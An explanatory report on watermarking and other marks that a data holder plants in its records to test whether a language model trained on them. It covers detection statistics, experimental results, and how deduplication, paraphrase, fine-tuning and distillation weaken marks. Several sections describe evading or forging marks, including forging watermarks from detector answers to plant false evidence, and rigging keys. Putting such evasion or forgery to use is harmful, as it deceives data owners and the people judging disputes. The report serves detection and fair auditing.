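The threshold of 0.00005 for testing 200 models corresponds to a z-score of 3.89. An expected z-score of 3.89 would give a power of 50%, because chance lowers the actual score as often as it raises it. A power of 80% requires an expected score of about 4.73. With *s* at one percentage point, the institute needs about 56,000 scored tokens. Halving *s* quadruples the number to about 224,000, and reducing *s* to a tenth of a point raises it to 5.6 million.

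On the watermarked science test ARC-Easy, 53% of a heavily exposed model's 47,000 scored predictions were green. For these numbers, the formula gives a z-score of 13 and a p-value of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the 10⁻³⁹ that Sander and colleagues reported.

The institute can't increase *N* at will, because in reading mode a model makes one prediction at each position and repeats the same predictions if it is fed the same page again. Repeated phrases also add little. If a model always predicts "infection" after "route of", and that token happens to be green, counting it in 500 records would treat one chance result as 500 pieces of evidence. The tester therefore counts each combination of window and token once.

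This rule left 47,000 of the 112,000 tokens in ARC-Easy. At the same rate, getting 56,000 scored tokens would take about 133,000 tokens of rephrased notes, or roughly a thousand records with 130 tokens each. Laboratory notes are probably more repetitive than test questions, so the institute should allow for more notes than this. The measurements don't count toward the total because they carry no mark.

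A large *N* also magnifies the effect of any error in *g*, such as the bias that Fernandez and colleagues found with WaterMax. If the true value of *g* is 50.2% instead of the assumed 50%, a model that never trained on the marked data will have an expected z-score of 4 over a million scored tokens. Ranking the true key's score against the scores of unused keys avoids the need to assume a value for *g*.

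### Repetition matters more than volume

The size of *s* depends on the training, and the formula doesn't predict it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured *s* using 1,500 documents about invented events, written in the style of blog posts and news articles. They divided the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups and rephrased them with a green-list watermark, using a different key for each group. Then they trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, an existing Alibaba model, on half of the groups, mixed with ordinary text.

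Each training run used 131 million tokens and included the marked documents between one and 16 times. Text marked with any one key made up between about 0.05% (71,000 tokens) and 6.3% (8.3 million tokens) of the run. Each marked model had a comparison model trained on the original wording of the same documents.

Some of these runs contained about the same number of marked tokens per key but differed in how often the text repeated. The table gives p-values averaged on a logarithmic scale.

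| Documents under one key | Planned passes | Marked tokens in training | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 2 | 1.14 million | 0.39 |
| 375 | 4 | 1.12 million | 0.05 |
| About 188 | 8 | 1.09 million | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| About 94 | 16 | 1.05 million | 10⁻²¹ |

Training on 94 documents for 16 passes left a clear trace in the model, while training on 750 documents for two passes left almost none. The difference is very large, even though the p-values below one in a million are extrapolations.

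After one or two passes, the typical p-value was above 0.18 for every group size. More distinct text helped once there was enough repetition. At 16 passes, going from 94 documents to 750 lowered the p-value from 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁸⁷. In the formula, repetition mainly raises *s*, and distinct text raises *N*. The institute controls how much text it marks but not how often the company trains on it.

The tester also loses some evidence by not knowing how the company arranged its training data. Training software joins documents and cuts them into chunks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who used chunks of 4,096 tokens, tested their models on single documents, as a data holder would, and on the exact chunks from training. With four groups and two passes, the AUC was 0.72 on single documents and a perfect 1 on the original chunks.

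### Runs of ten billion tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues next diluted the marks much further, putting 750 marked documents, about half a million tokens, into training runs of 10.5 billion tokens. Some runs continued training the existing Qwen model, and others started from random weights. Each run included the marked documents 1, 4, 8 or 16 times. Repeated copies were either scattered throughout the run or inserted as complete sets at regular intervals. The ranges in the table cover the different schedules.

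| Passes | Share of training tokens | Typical p-value, existing model | Typical p-value, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.019% | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.038% | 0.02 | 0.0001 to 0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.077% | 0.0002 to 0.007 | One in a million or less |

When models were trained from scratch for 16 passes, the true key ranked first among a million in every marked model. But each training schedule had only two marked models and two clean ones, so these results are rough.

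The p-values for the existing model overstate how detectable the watermark was, because one of the two keys was the warm one. With 16 scattered passes, the AUC was only 0.75, even though the typical p-value was 0.007. It isn't clear why training from scratch left a stronger trace, but perhaps a few passes can't change an existing model's established wording patterns.

### Detection and gains in test scores

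The watermarked benchmarks of Sander and colleagues show how the trace that marked text leaves in a model compares with what the model gains from that text. In those runs, 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training batches consisted of the rephrased questions and their answers. These batches fell in the middle half of training, and each contained all three tests.

A model might do better only because it recognises the format from training. To measure a more general gain, Sander and colleagues presented each question as one a professor had asked during a lecture. The score on ARC-Easy was 4.3 percentage points higher with four replaced batches than with none, 9.5 points higher with eight, and 18.2 points higher with 16. The gains were nearly twice as large in the original format.

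Working backwards from the p-values for ARC-Easy, we can use the formula to infer that the green rate rose by about 0.7 points after four batches, 1 point after eight and 3 points after 16. A model can therefore gain several points on a benchmark while its preference for green tokens barely changes.

Eight batches raised scores by about ten points on all three tests, but the evidence was much weaker for ARC-Challenge, the smallest test, than for the MMLU questions. After four batches, ARC-Challenge scores had risen by three points, but the p-value was 0.06, so the tester couldn't have distinguished the gain from luck.

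### What comparisons of losses require

In the runs of ten billion tokens, the loss comparisons of Kirchenbauer and colleagues also separated models that had trained on a group of documents from those that hadn't in nine of the ten schedules, whether training started from the existing model or from scratch. They worked for most of the single-pass schedules, where the watermark failed.

Losses on single documents were weak evidence, giving AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60 after one pass. Averaging over 750 documents made the small differences detectable, much as scoring thousands of tokens does for a watermark.

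The methods make different demands on the data holder:

- A watermark test requires the holder to mark the data before release. It also needs the model's most likely next token at each position in the marked text.
- A comparison of losses leaves the data unchanged but needs token probabilities, as well as similar documents that the company hasn't trained on.
- The most sensitive methods compare the suspect model with reference models that did or didn't train on the documents. The holder needs enough computing power to train these, and must know a good deal about how the company built its own model.

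An institute that produces new records every month could meet the second set of demands by withholding a random selection of them. Because the selection is random, comparing the withheld records with the shared ones could even yield a valid p-value. But the approved researchers couldn't use the withheld records, and the test would still need token probabilities, which many providers don't offer.

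### What each kind of access allows

Reading mode is easy with open weights, because the tester can run the model on the whole corpus. Through a company's API, the tester may have to send a separate query for every token, adding one more token of the marked text to the prompt each time. The institute's 133,000 tokens of notes would then take about 133,000 queries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues doubt this is practical with leading models' APIs. They used reading mode anyway, because a mildly exposed model's free answers don't give low enough p-values.

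Freely generated answers also yield fewer usable tokens. In the fine-tuning experiments of Sander and colleagues, the closed-access test needed about 1.5 million generated tokens to get 600,000 that it could score. The open-access test reached lower p-values with 225,000. Generating more text eventually stopped helping.

Huang and colleagues had little success when they looked for green tokens in free answers, perhaps partly because they scored only 60,000 to 110,000 tokens per test. By the formula, with the same *s*, that would give a z-score two to three times lower than 600,000 tokens would.

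*Leave No TRACE* (2025) tries to get more evidence from each generated token. Its watermark assigns every token several random scores instead of just marking it green or not. The test counts only positions where another model assigns similar probabilities to several continuations, since fine-tuning tends to change a model's predictions most there. Its formula for z is the same as 2*s*√*N*, except that each token counts as several.

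The tester still has to choose what share of the positions to keep. Huang and colleagues tried five shares, and the best one ranged from 25% to 100% depending on the model and dataset. Trying all five counts as running five tests when judging significance.

Their own word-pair test usually uses 20,000 answers, but with undiluted data, 5,000 were enough for a p-value below 0.01 on all three benchmarks. The table gives the median p-values from their dilution experiment, in which they mixed the marked ARC-Challenge questions with 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 abstracts.

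| Marked share of fine-tuning tokens | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3.3% | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |
| 1.6% | 0.26 | 0.0009 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.7% | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.048 |

None of the p-values for diluted data would meet the threshold of 0.00005 for testing 200 models. The test could support an accusation against one company if the institute already suspected that company and had fixed its threshold in advance, but the test isn't strong enough for routine screening.

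| Access | Tests it allows | What the tester has to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Reading mode, losses on secret strings, comparisons of losses, tests of an image classifier's weights | Run the model on the marked corpus | Detection with less than 0.1% marked text in training from scratch |
| Token probabilities | Reading mode and tests based on losses, if the provider returns probabilities for text that the tester supplies | Send up to one query per token | The same tests as with open weights, but possibly too expensive |
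| Generated text only | Green tokens in answers, word pairs, questions about invented facts | Collect thousands of answers | Detection in fine-tuning with about 1% marked text, though not in every model |

An inspector with legal powers could ask for more access than the public gets. For example, the company could run the reading-mode test on its own computers without handing over the weights. The inspector would then need some assurance that the company had tested the right model.

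### How far the results extend to the largest models

Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024 were trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). That is about 1,400 times as many as in the longest runs of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and newer models may have used more. The largest Evo 2 model's training data are on a similar scale to Llama 3's.

Marked text left a clear trace after 16 passes when it made up 0.077% of the training data. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, that share would be about 11.6 billion tokens. If the institute had a million tokens of marked notes and the company trained on them 16 times, they would make up about 0.0001%.

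There is some evidence that the marked data's share of the corpus is important, though it may not be what matters most. The Hubble project trained models with one billion or eight billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted passages up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised a passage less well.

Timing also mattered, because models could forget passages that appeared only early in training. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models from scratch in a single pass over the data. When they tested the models on the original training chunks, the p-value fell from 0.13 for the earliest insertion to 0.0002 for the latest.

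Larger models may partly make up for the dilution, since Wei, Wang and Jia found that random strings stayed detectable when they enlarged both the model and the dataset by up to sixfold. Extending that result to a thousandfold increase is a guess. None of these experiments tested a green-list watermark in a model trained on trillions of tokens and then further trained into a chat assistant. Researchers have tried the word-pair test and the one known test on DNA only in fine-tuning.

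The institute has a better chance of detecting a company that fine-tunes an existing model on specialist data. With a single pass, a million marked tokens would make up about 0.8% of a 131-million-token run, well within the range that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested. But their results suggest that one pass wouldn't be enough, because the typical p-value didn't fall below 0.00005 for every group size until the model had trained on the documents about eight times.

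## What deduplication, paraphrase and distillation do to a mark

The estimates so far assume that the marked notes reach the model exactly as the institute released them. But before training, a developer removes repeated text, discards low-quality text and sometimes rewrites what is left. Most developers then train the model further, and another company may use its output to train a second model. Any of these steps can weaken a mark, even if nobody is looking for one.

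### Removing duplicates

Developers remove repeated text because it wastes computing time and encourages memorisation. The usual method for repeated passages comes from the 2021 paper *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. A program sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts identical passages next to each other. It then deletes repeats of 50 tokens or more.

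Other programs look for whole documents that are nearly identical. They break each document into overlapping runs of, for example, 13 tokens. They then estimate each pair's Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs the two documents share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. The developers of SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens, dropped documents with a similarity above 0.8. This removed 49.6% of their raw data, according to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*.

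A rule like this could remove the institute's mark if the company also has an unmarked copy of the same record. Suppose the record is 500 tokens long and the institute adds a random 20-token string at the end. The marked copy then contains 508 runs of 13 tokens, and 488 of them also occur in the unmarked copy. The similarity is 0.96, so the program keeps only one copy, possibly the unmarked one. Rephrasing the whole record with a green-list watermark makes this much less likely. When Huang and colleagues rephrased test questions that way, only 7% to 12% of the three-word runs stayed the same.

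Cui and colleagues ran both kinds of program on 10 million tokens of web text that contained one of three marks:

- **Random strings:** ten copies of a string of 10 characters, placed inside existing documents. Both programs missed them, because the strings were far shorter than 50 tokens and made up little of each document.
- **Identical passages:** 25 copies of a 100-token passage, also inside existing documents. The search for repeated passages removed about half of them.
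- **Invented facts:** 25 differently worded passages about Heritage Pie. Both programs missed these too, since the longest phrase they had in common was "The Heritage Pie is a".

The result for random strings may not hold for longer ones, such as the 80-character strings that Wei and colleagues used. Random characters split into more tokens than ordinary words do, so a string that long could approach the 50-token limit.

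Deduplication is also imperfect. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that, in models with 1.5 billion weights, it reduced memorisation of passages that had originally appeared up to about 100 times. It didn't help with passages that had appeared more often, perhaps because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some copies.

Green-list watermarks also depend on repetition, but only of windows a few tokens long, and neither program would remove such short repeats. Sander and colleagues deleted near-duplicate instructions before fine-tuning and still found a strong trace. But a green-list watermark also requires the model to train on the same text several times, about eight in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments. If the institute's notes leaked to eight websites, deduplication could reduce the copies to one, and the model would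 then train on the notes again only if the company made several passes through its data.

### Copies that almost match

A data holder can avoid the 50-token rule by making each copy of a passage slightly different. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested this by putting ten copies of a 100-token copyright trap in each of 100 books and fine-tuning CroissantLLM on the books. With identical copies, the AUC was 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered it only to 0.87, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. Evading the 50-token rule took four replacements if they were spread evenly through the passage and eight if they were placed randomly.

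In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, the same researchers measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation compared with an exact one. They call this the exact duplicate equivalent, ρ:

ρ = number of exact copies with the same effect / number of altered copies

If ten altered copies make a passage as easy to detect as six exact copies would, ρ is 0.6. The table gives the results for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model.

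| Change to each copy of a 100-token passage | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| Blocks shuffled until 10% of token pairs are in reverse order | 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.13 |

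Paraphrases did poorly because this kind of memorization depends mostly on exact tokens. A copy with 20 of its 100 tokens replaced by random ones is garbled, yet it contributed as much to memorization as a GPT-4o paraphrase that kept the meaning. The paraphrases that shared the most four-token runs with the original contributed the most.

The models in this experiment had at most a few billion weights, and the researchers trained existing models further instead of starting from scratch. Larger models may behave differently. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates. This would make invented facts more effective as marks, because every rewording repeats the same fact, but it would do little for a random string, which has no meaning to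 preserve.

Altered copies are common in real training data. The researchers estimated that passages occurring about 1,000 times in SlimPajama each have about 4,000 near-copies that differ by 14 edits or fewer. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for instance, follow a template and differ mainly in the name and a few facts. Even after the researchers simulated removing 50-token repeats, each passage still had about 2,500 copies within 20 edits. A trap with slight variations would therefore not be unusual, especially among laboratory records that follow a template.

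### Quality filters

Developers also try to remove spam, gibberish and badly formatted text, and random strings seem easy to catch this way. Cui and colleagues tested a filter built to find marks, rather than an ordinary quality filter. For every run of five, ten or 20 tokens, it recorded how often the run occurred and how badly another language model predicted it. Random strings and identical passages stood out clearly from the surrounding text, but the passages about Heritage Pie didn't. Filtering out those passages would also have removed much of the ordinary text.

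An ordinary filter that scores whole pages may well keep a 300-word page that contains ten odd characters. The gibberish passages used by Bouaziz and colleagues are more likely to be filtered out. Lookalike letters could disappear even earlier, when the text is cleaned. Cui and colleagues removed web links and non-English characters from the text before their test, which would have deleted any Cyrillic letters and left misspelled words behind.

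Watermarks based on word choice have been tested with a stricter filter. In *TextSeal*, a model wrote step-by-step solutions to 5,000 maths problems under each of three watermarks. The filter kept only complete solutions with correct answers and no long repeats. About 48% of the unmarked solutions passed, as did about the same share of those with two of the watermarks, but only 40% passed with the third, Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max always makes the same choice after the same window when the probabilities are the same, so the text can get stuck in a loop. A filter against repetition can therefore unintentionally remove more marked text than unmarked text. All three watermarks were still easy to detect in models trained on the remaining solutions.

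### Edits and paraphrases

Developers sometimes have a language model reword their training data, as the team behind the German and English model did when it accidentally included a test. What is left of a mark depends on the form it takes:

- Random strings, lookalike letters and invisible characters exist only as exact characters. A model that rewords the page will probably leave them out.
- A green-list watermark lies in the choice of each word after the words just before it, so it survives only where several words in a row stay the same.
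- The secret word pairs of Huang and colleagues only have to occur in the same question, in any order.
- An invented fact lies in the meaning. A rewritten passage should still say that Heritage Pie comes from Argentina.

The paraphrases in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* give a rough idea of how much of a green-list watermark survives paraphrasing. If the watermark chooses each green list from the previous two tokens, it survives only where those two tokens and the one after them stay together. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared on average 48 two-token runs and 29 four-token runs with the 100-token original, while Llama 3's shared 17 and eight. The number of shared three-token runs should fall between these figures, so a paraphrase by GPT-4o might keep between a third and a half of the places where the watermark could act, and one by Llama 3 far fewer.

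Huang and colleagues tested lighter changes to the marked questions. They deleted random words, replaced words with synonyms, or inserted emojis, changing 20% of the text in two of the test sets and 30% in the third. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the altered questions. They ran the green-list test with open access to the model, STAMP with token probabilities, and the word-pair test with only generated text.

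| Test set, share changed | Mark | Unchanged | Words deleted | Synonyms | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 20% | STAMP | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MMLU, 20% | Green list | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MMLU, 20% | Word pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.008 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |
| ARC-Challenge, 20% | STAMP | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| ARC-Challenge, 20% | Green list | 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
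| ARC-Challenge, 20% | Word pairs | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| ARC-Easy, 30% | STAMP | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ARC-Easy, 30% | Green list | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.06 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| ARC-Easy, 30% | Word pairs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The green-list watermark had the lowest p-values before the changes and weakened the most after them. Deletion is especially harmful to it because it relies on three consecutive words. If 20% of words are deleted at random, three consecutive words all survive only 51% of the time, while both words of a secret pair survive 64% of the time. At 30% deletion, the figures are 34% and 49%.

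This reasoning doesn't explain why adding emojis, which leaves every word pair intact, raised the p-value on MMLU from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.03. Perhaps training on questions full of emojis changes the questions the model writes for the tester. The p-values for altered text are also averages over five altered versions of the data, so one weak run can account for most of the average. For example, one p-value of 0.15 and four close to zero would average 0.03.

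Only one of the 27 averages for altered text is below 0.00005, the threshold for testing 200 models. The rows for 20% and 30% also differ in their questions, so comparing them doesn't show how the damage grows with the amount of editing.

### Later training

After the main training run, a developer usually trains a model further to answer questions and follow instructions. If the institute's notes were in the main run, this later training could overwrite part of the trace they left.

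Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model on instructions, 10% of which carried a green-list watermark, then fine-tuned it again on human-written conversations. The average log₁₀ of the p-value rose from −15 to −8. These values correspond to z-scores of 7.9 and 5.6, so the model's preference for green tokens fell by only about 30%, even though the logarithm shrank by about half.

Invented facts survived later training slightly better. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned their model on trivia questions after it had learned the invented facts about Heritage Pie, the z-score went from −5.4 to −4.6, a loss of about 14%. They also cite earlier work in which later training erased random strings faster than facts in ordinary language. Later training on a billion tokens of unmarked text had no effect on the secret prompts and responses of Bouaziz and colleagues.

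All of these runs were short compared with what a large company might do. Sander and colleagues made the second fine-tuning as long as the first, and Cui and colleagues trained on the trivia questions only once.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher was trained on the institute's data, the student may pick up some of the same abilities even though its developer never had the data. The institute would want to know whether the student also picks up the mark.

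Sablayrolles and colleagues tested distillation on image classifiers. They trained a teacher on marked images, trained a student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for all 1,000 classes, and looked for the mark in the student's weights. The p-value was about 0.03 (log₁₀ p = −1.58) with 1% of the teacher's images marked, 0.0009 (−3.07) with 2%, and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ (−13.60) with 5%.

Distillation made the trace much weaker. A model trained directly on images, 2% of them marked, had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Sablayrolles and colleagues don't say which images they used to train the student. If some were marked, part of the trace may have come from the images rather than the teacher.

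The student trained by Sablayrolles and colleagues had an advantage that students of language models often lack, because it learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives green tokens a total probability of 51% at some point in a text, where an unmarked model would give them 50%. A student trained on the full probabilities gets the 51% directly, while one trained on generated text gets a single token, which is green or not. It takes about 2,500 such tokens for the random variation in the share of green ones to become as small as the one-point difference. If the teacher always writes its most likely token, a small shift in probability may not change the text at all. Sablayrolles and colleagues didn't train a student on single labels for comparison, so they didn't measure the size of this advantage.

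A mark can still pass to a student model through generated text if the text is full of it. In the *TextSeal* experiment, a student with 3 billion weights trained on the filtered maths solutions of a teacher with 14 billion. The reading-mode test then scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens of the same solutions for each watermark. It clearly detected all three watermarks, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁴ for TextSeal's own before extra weight was given to the positions where the teacher had been least certain. The student's score on a test of school-level maths problems also rose, from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, depending on the watermark.

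This result is only limited encouragement for the institute, because the teacher generated its text with the watermark switched on. A teacher that had only trained on the institute's notes would produce text with a much weaker trace. Suppose the notes contain 25 percentage points more green tokens than ordinary text, and the teacher's predictions contain three points more, about an eighth as much. If the student picks up an eighth of the teacher's excess, it has less than 0.4 points. By the formula for power, the test would need about 6,200 scored tokens to detect the trace in the teacher's output 80% of the time, and about 430,000 to detect it in the student's. Nobody has shown that the same fraction passes on each time, but the example illustrates how much a second step can weaken the evidence.

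The student's training text may also be about a different subject from the teacher's marked text. A teacher that learned to prefer green tokens from virology notes would show that preference after the token windows in those notes, few of which occur in text about cooking. Sander and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model on marked English text and tested it in other languages. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in the four other languages. The experiment didn't involve distillation, but it suggests that a green-list watermark would transfer poorly to a student through text on other subjects. The *TextSeal* experiment doesn't test this, because the student was trained and tested on the same solutions.

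A mark in a teacher model's behavior may pass even to a student that never receives the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student learns only from the scores the teacher gives its answers, yet it picks up a mark in the form of its answers and in how it solves problems. The mark also appears on material beyond the data used to create it, and it remains detectable after further training.

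*Asking Back* (2026) also uses a behavioural mark. The researchers trained students from three model families on the outputs of one Llama teacher and had another model judge how often the behaviour appeared. In one condition, a student showed it in 32.0% of cases, compared with 17.8% for the teacher. Training may have amplified the behaviour, or the judge may have counted similar behaviour that the student had learned elsewhere.

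Companies would have little reason to avoid marked outputs for the sake of quality. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), 100 student models trained on watermarked maths solutions did about as well as one trained on unmarked solutions.

These behavioural marks and watermarked solutions protect the outputs of a teacher model that their owner controls, whereas the institute controls only its dataset. Of the experiments described here, the one by Sablayrolles and colleagues is closest to the institute's situation, although it used images.

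### Results for each type of mark

An empty cell means that none of the experiments described here tested the combination.

| Mark | Deduplication | Ordinary quality filter | Edits or paraphrase | Later training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 10-character strings survived | | | Fades faster than facts | |
| Lookalike letters | | | | | |
| Identical passages | About half removed | | A paraphrase counts as 0.13 to 0.34 of a copy | | |
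| Slightly varied passages | Four evenly spaced changes evade the 50-token rule | | | | |
| Invented facts | Survived | | Varied wording weakens them slightly | z-score from −5.4 to −4.6 | |
| Secret prompt and response | | | | No change after a billion tokens | |
| Green list or Gumbel-max | Detected after removal of near-duplicates | Detected after filtering of maths solutions | p from about 10⁻⁸ to between 0.002 and 0.05 with 20% changed | p from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ | Detected when the teacher wrote with the watermark on |
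| Word pairs | | | p from below 10⁻⁴ to between 10⁻⁶ and 0.03 with 20% changed | | |
| Image marks | | | Survive random cropping | | p = 0.0009 with 2% of the teacher's images marked |

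## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

A mark meant for filtering has to be easy to recognise, so that an honest company can leave the institute's marked files out of training. A mark meant as evidence has to be hard to recognise, because a dishonest company that spots it can drop the marked items, or clean them, and train on the rest. Most of the experiments so far involved trainers who weren't looking for a mark.

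### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can filter | Who can test a model | Whom the others have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public string | Any developer | Anyone | Developers, to run the filter |
| Secret key held by the institute | Nobody outside the institute | The institute | The institute, to draw the key at random, guard it and report its tests honestly |
| Secret key held by an inspectorate | Developers who submit their corpus for a check | The inspectorate | The inspectorate, with the key and with developers' training data |
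| Public string and secret mark in the same files | Any developer, using the string | Anyone for the string, the key holder for the secret mark | Developers to filter, and the key holder to test honestly |

A public string takes almost no effort to add and works even for developers the institute has never heard of. It suits data that developers are more likely to train on through carelessness than bad faith.

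A secret key held by the institute gives much better evidence and requires no new organisation. But a developer that downloads a leaked copy cannot detect the mark. It may train on the data in good faith and later face an accusation from the institute, which also holds the key and runs the test.

An inspectorate could hold the keys of many institutes and check a developer's corpus against all of them at once. The closest known proposal comes from research on stolen models. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a judge could create the secret test items instead of the accuser. The owner would have to involve the judge in every model release, even without a dispute. An inspectorate would likewise have to take part in every release of marked data.

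A dishonest developer can also use the inspectorate's answers to learn which documents to clean. The answers might also help someone forge the mark. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, assembled 1,000 texts without the key, using only a green-list detector's answers, and all of them passed as watermarked. Someone could plant such texts in a rival's training data, which is the kind of false flag that Bloomfield and colleagues want to rule out.

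The inspectorate could limit requests and give one answer for a whole collection. But a developer told only that some of its million documents are marked won't know which ones to remove. If the inspectorate instead returns the collection without the marked documents, the developer can identify them by comparing the two versions. This arrangement therefore seems best suited to a small group of licensed developers who have something to lose if they misuse the answers.

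Using both a public string and a secret mark is probably the best choice for the institute, provided that it generates the two separately, so that nobody can infer the key from the string. An honest developer drops the files on finding the string and never trains on the secret mark, while one who deletes the string but keeps the text still trains on it. The string may lead a developer to suspect that the file contains a second mark, but if they drop the file as a result, the institute has still kept it out of training.

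### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. A method is hard to hide because staff and contractors know it and researchers publish similar ones. It is also hard to replace, while a new key can be generated in seconds.

The institute can therefore announce that it uses a green-list watermark and publish the window length, the scoring rules and the threshold. Outsiders can then use their own keys to check the error rate, as Huang and colleagues did when they found that STAMP flagged too many models that had not been trained on the marked data.

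Some marks don't meet Kerckhoffs's standard. A developer who knows that an institute uses lookalike letters can search for them without the key, and a long random string stands out from ordinary prose. Green lists do better, because the marked text consists of ordinary words and a developer who knows only the method can't tell which of them are green. Someone who collects enough answers from a detector could still begin to list the green tokens after common windows. Luan and colleagues note that longer windows make such a list harder to compile, but that each edit to the text then damages more of the mark. They settled on a window of two tokens.

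Sablayrolles and colleagues decided against using wrong labels to mark images because a simple look at a classifier's mistakes would expose the labels. They concede that an analysis of the features would probably still reveal their marking directions, so they claim resistance only to "blind attacks", such as a change of architecture, and leave Kerckhoffs's standard to later work. This is a serious weakness for a controlled corpus, since a company that knowingly took the data has a strong reason to look for a mark.

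A secret key doesn't guarantee that the mark will survive, because a trainer may be able to recognise marked items without the key and drop them. The institute can at least make the trainer lose more data this way by marking more of its records. A trainer that drops the marked records keeps nine tenths of the corpus if only a tenth are marked, but loses all of it if every record is marked.

### Checking the accuser

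Secrecy also makes it harder for an innocent company to defend itself. The random-string test by Wei and colleagues assumes that the holder chose one string at random before release, but the company can't check whether the holder did.

Suppose the institute is dishonest and wants to accuse a company whose model never trained on its data. It makes up 1,000 random strings and measures the model's loss on each. It then adds the string with the lowest loss to its files, claims that the string was there all along, and presents the other 999 as unused. The rank test gives a p-value of 0.001. An honest institute would get this result only once in 1,000 draws from a model that hadn't trained on its data, but the dishonest one gets it every time. With a million strings, it could get a p-value of one in a million.

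A judge who draws 999 fresh strings for the comparison won't reliably expose the trick. Because the institute's string is the best of 1,000, it will beat all the fresh ones about half the time and rank in the top ten about 99.9% of the time.

A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The institute puts the key in a file with some random padding and runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from the code or find a second file with the same code. The institute publishes the code before it releases the data. In a dispute, it hands over the file, and the company runs the same program to check whether the codes match. If they do, the company knows that the institute hasn't changed the key since publishing the code.

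Someone other than the institute has to confirm the date of the commitment. Liu and colleagues suggest posting it on a public bulletin board that records the time. Of the 16 methods they surveyed for proving that someone stole a model, most didn't explicitly require a dated commitment, and some didn't mention commitments at all.

The commitment should cover more than the key, because an institute that can choose its scoring rule or the records it tests can still pick a favourable result. In the system Luan and colleagues propose, the owner publishes a signed record before using the watermark. The record fixes the key, the tokenizer, the window length, the share of green tokens, the rule for counting repeats, the statistical test and the threshold. The institute could add a hash of the marked files to show that the key belongs to them.

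### Evidence rigged in advance

A dated commitment proves when the institute chose its key, but not that it chose the key at random. Liu and colleagues show how an accuser could exploit this gap in a dispute over a stolen model. The accuser normally submits test images with unusual answers that only its own model, or a copy of it, should give. The researchers prepared images that mislead many independent models in the same way. They could do this before the suspect model existed, so requiring a dated commitment would not prevent the attack.

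They tried it on six methods with three collections of images. The false claims succeeded against all six when the judge used a medium-strictness threshold. They also tested Amazon's commercial face-analysis service without knowing its architecture or training data. The service gave the accuser's answers on about 68% of the images, above the strictest threshold for any of the five methods scored this way, which was 59%. Preparing the images took about nine minutes, not counting the time to train the models used to make them.

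A dishonest data holder could do something similar with a warm key, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues found gives high scores even on models that never trained on the mark. The holder could try 1,000 keys on existing models, choose the warmest, commit to it and only then release the data. The commitment would predate the release, but the holder would have violated a condition of the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which requires drawing the key at random, independently of the model.

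The institute can rule this out by basing part of the key on a public random event, such as next week's lottery draw. It commits to a secret number before the draw, then combines that number with the result to make the key. The institute can't predict the draw, and outsiders can't work out the key without the secret number. It should publish only one commitment for each release, since otherwise it could prepare 1,000 and use the best one after the draw. If the key turns out to be warm and the institute wants to replace it, it should announce that and wait for another draw.

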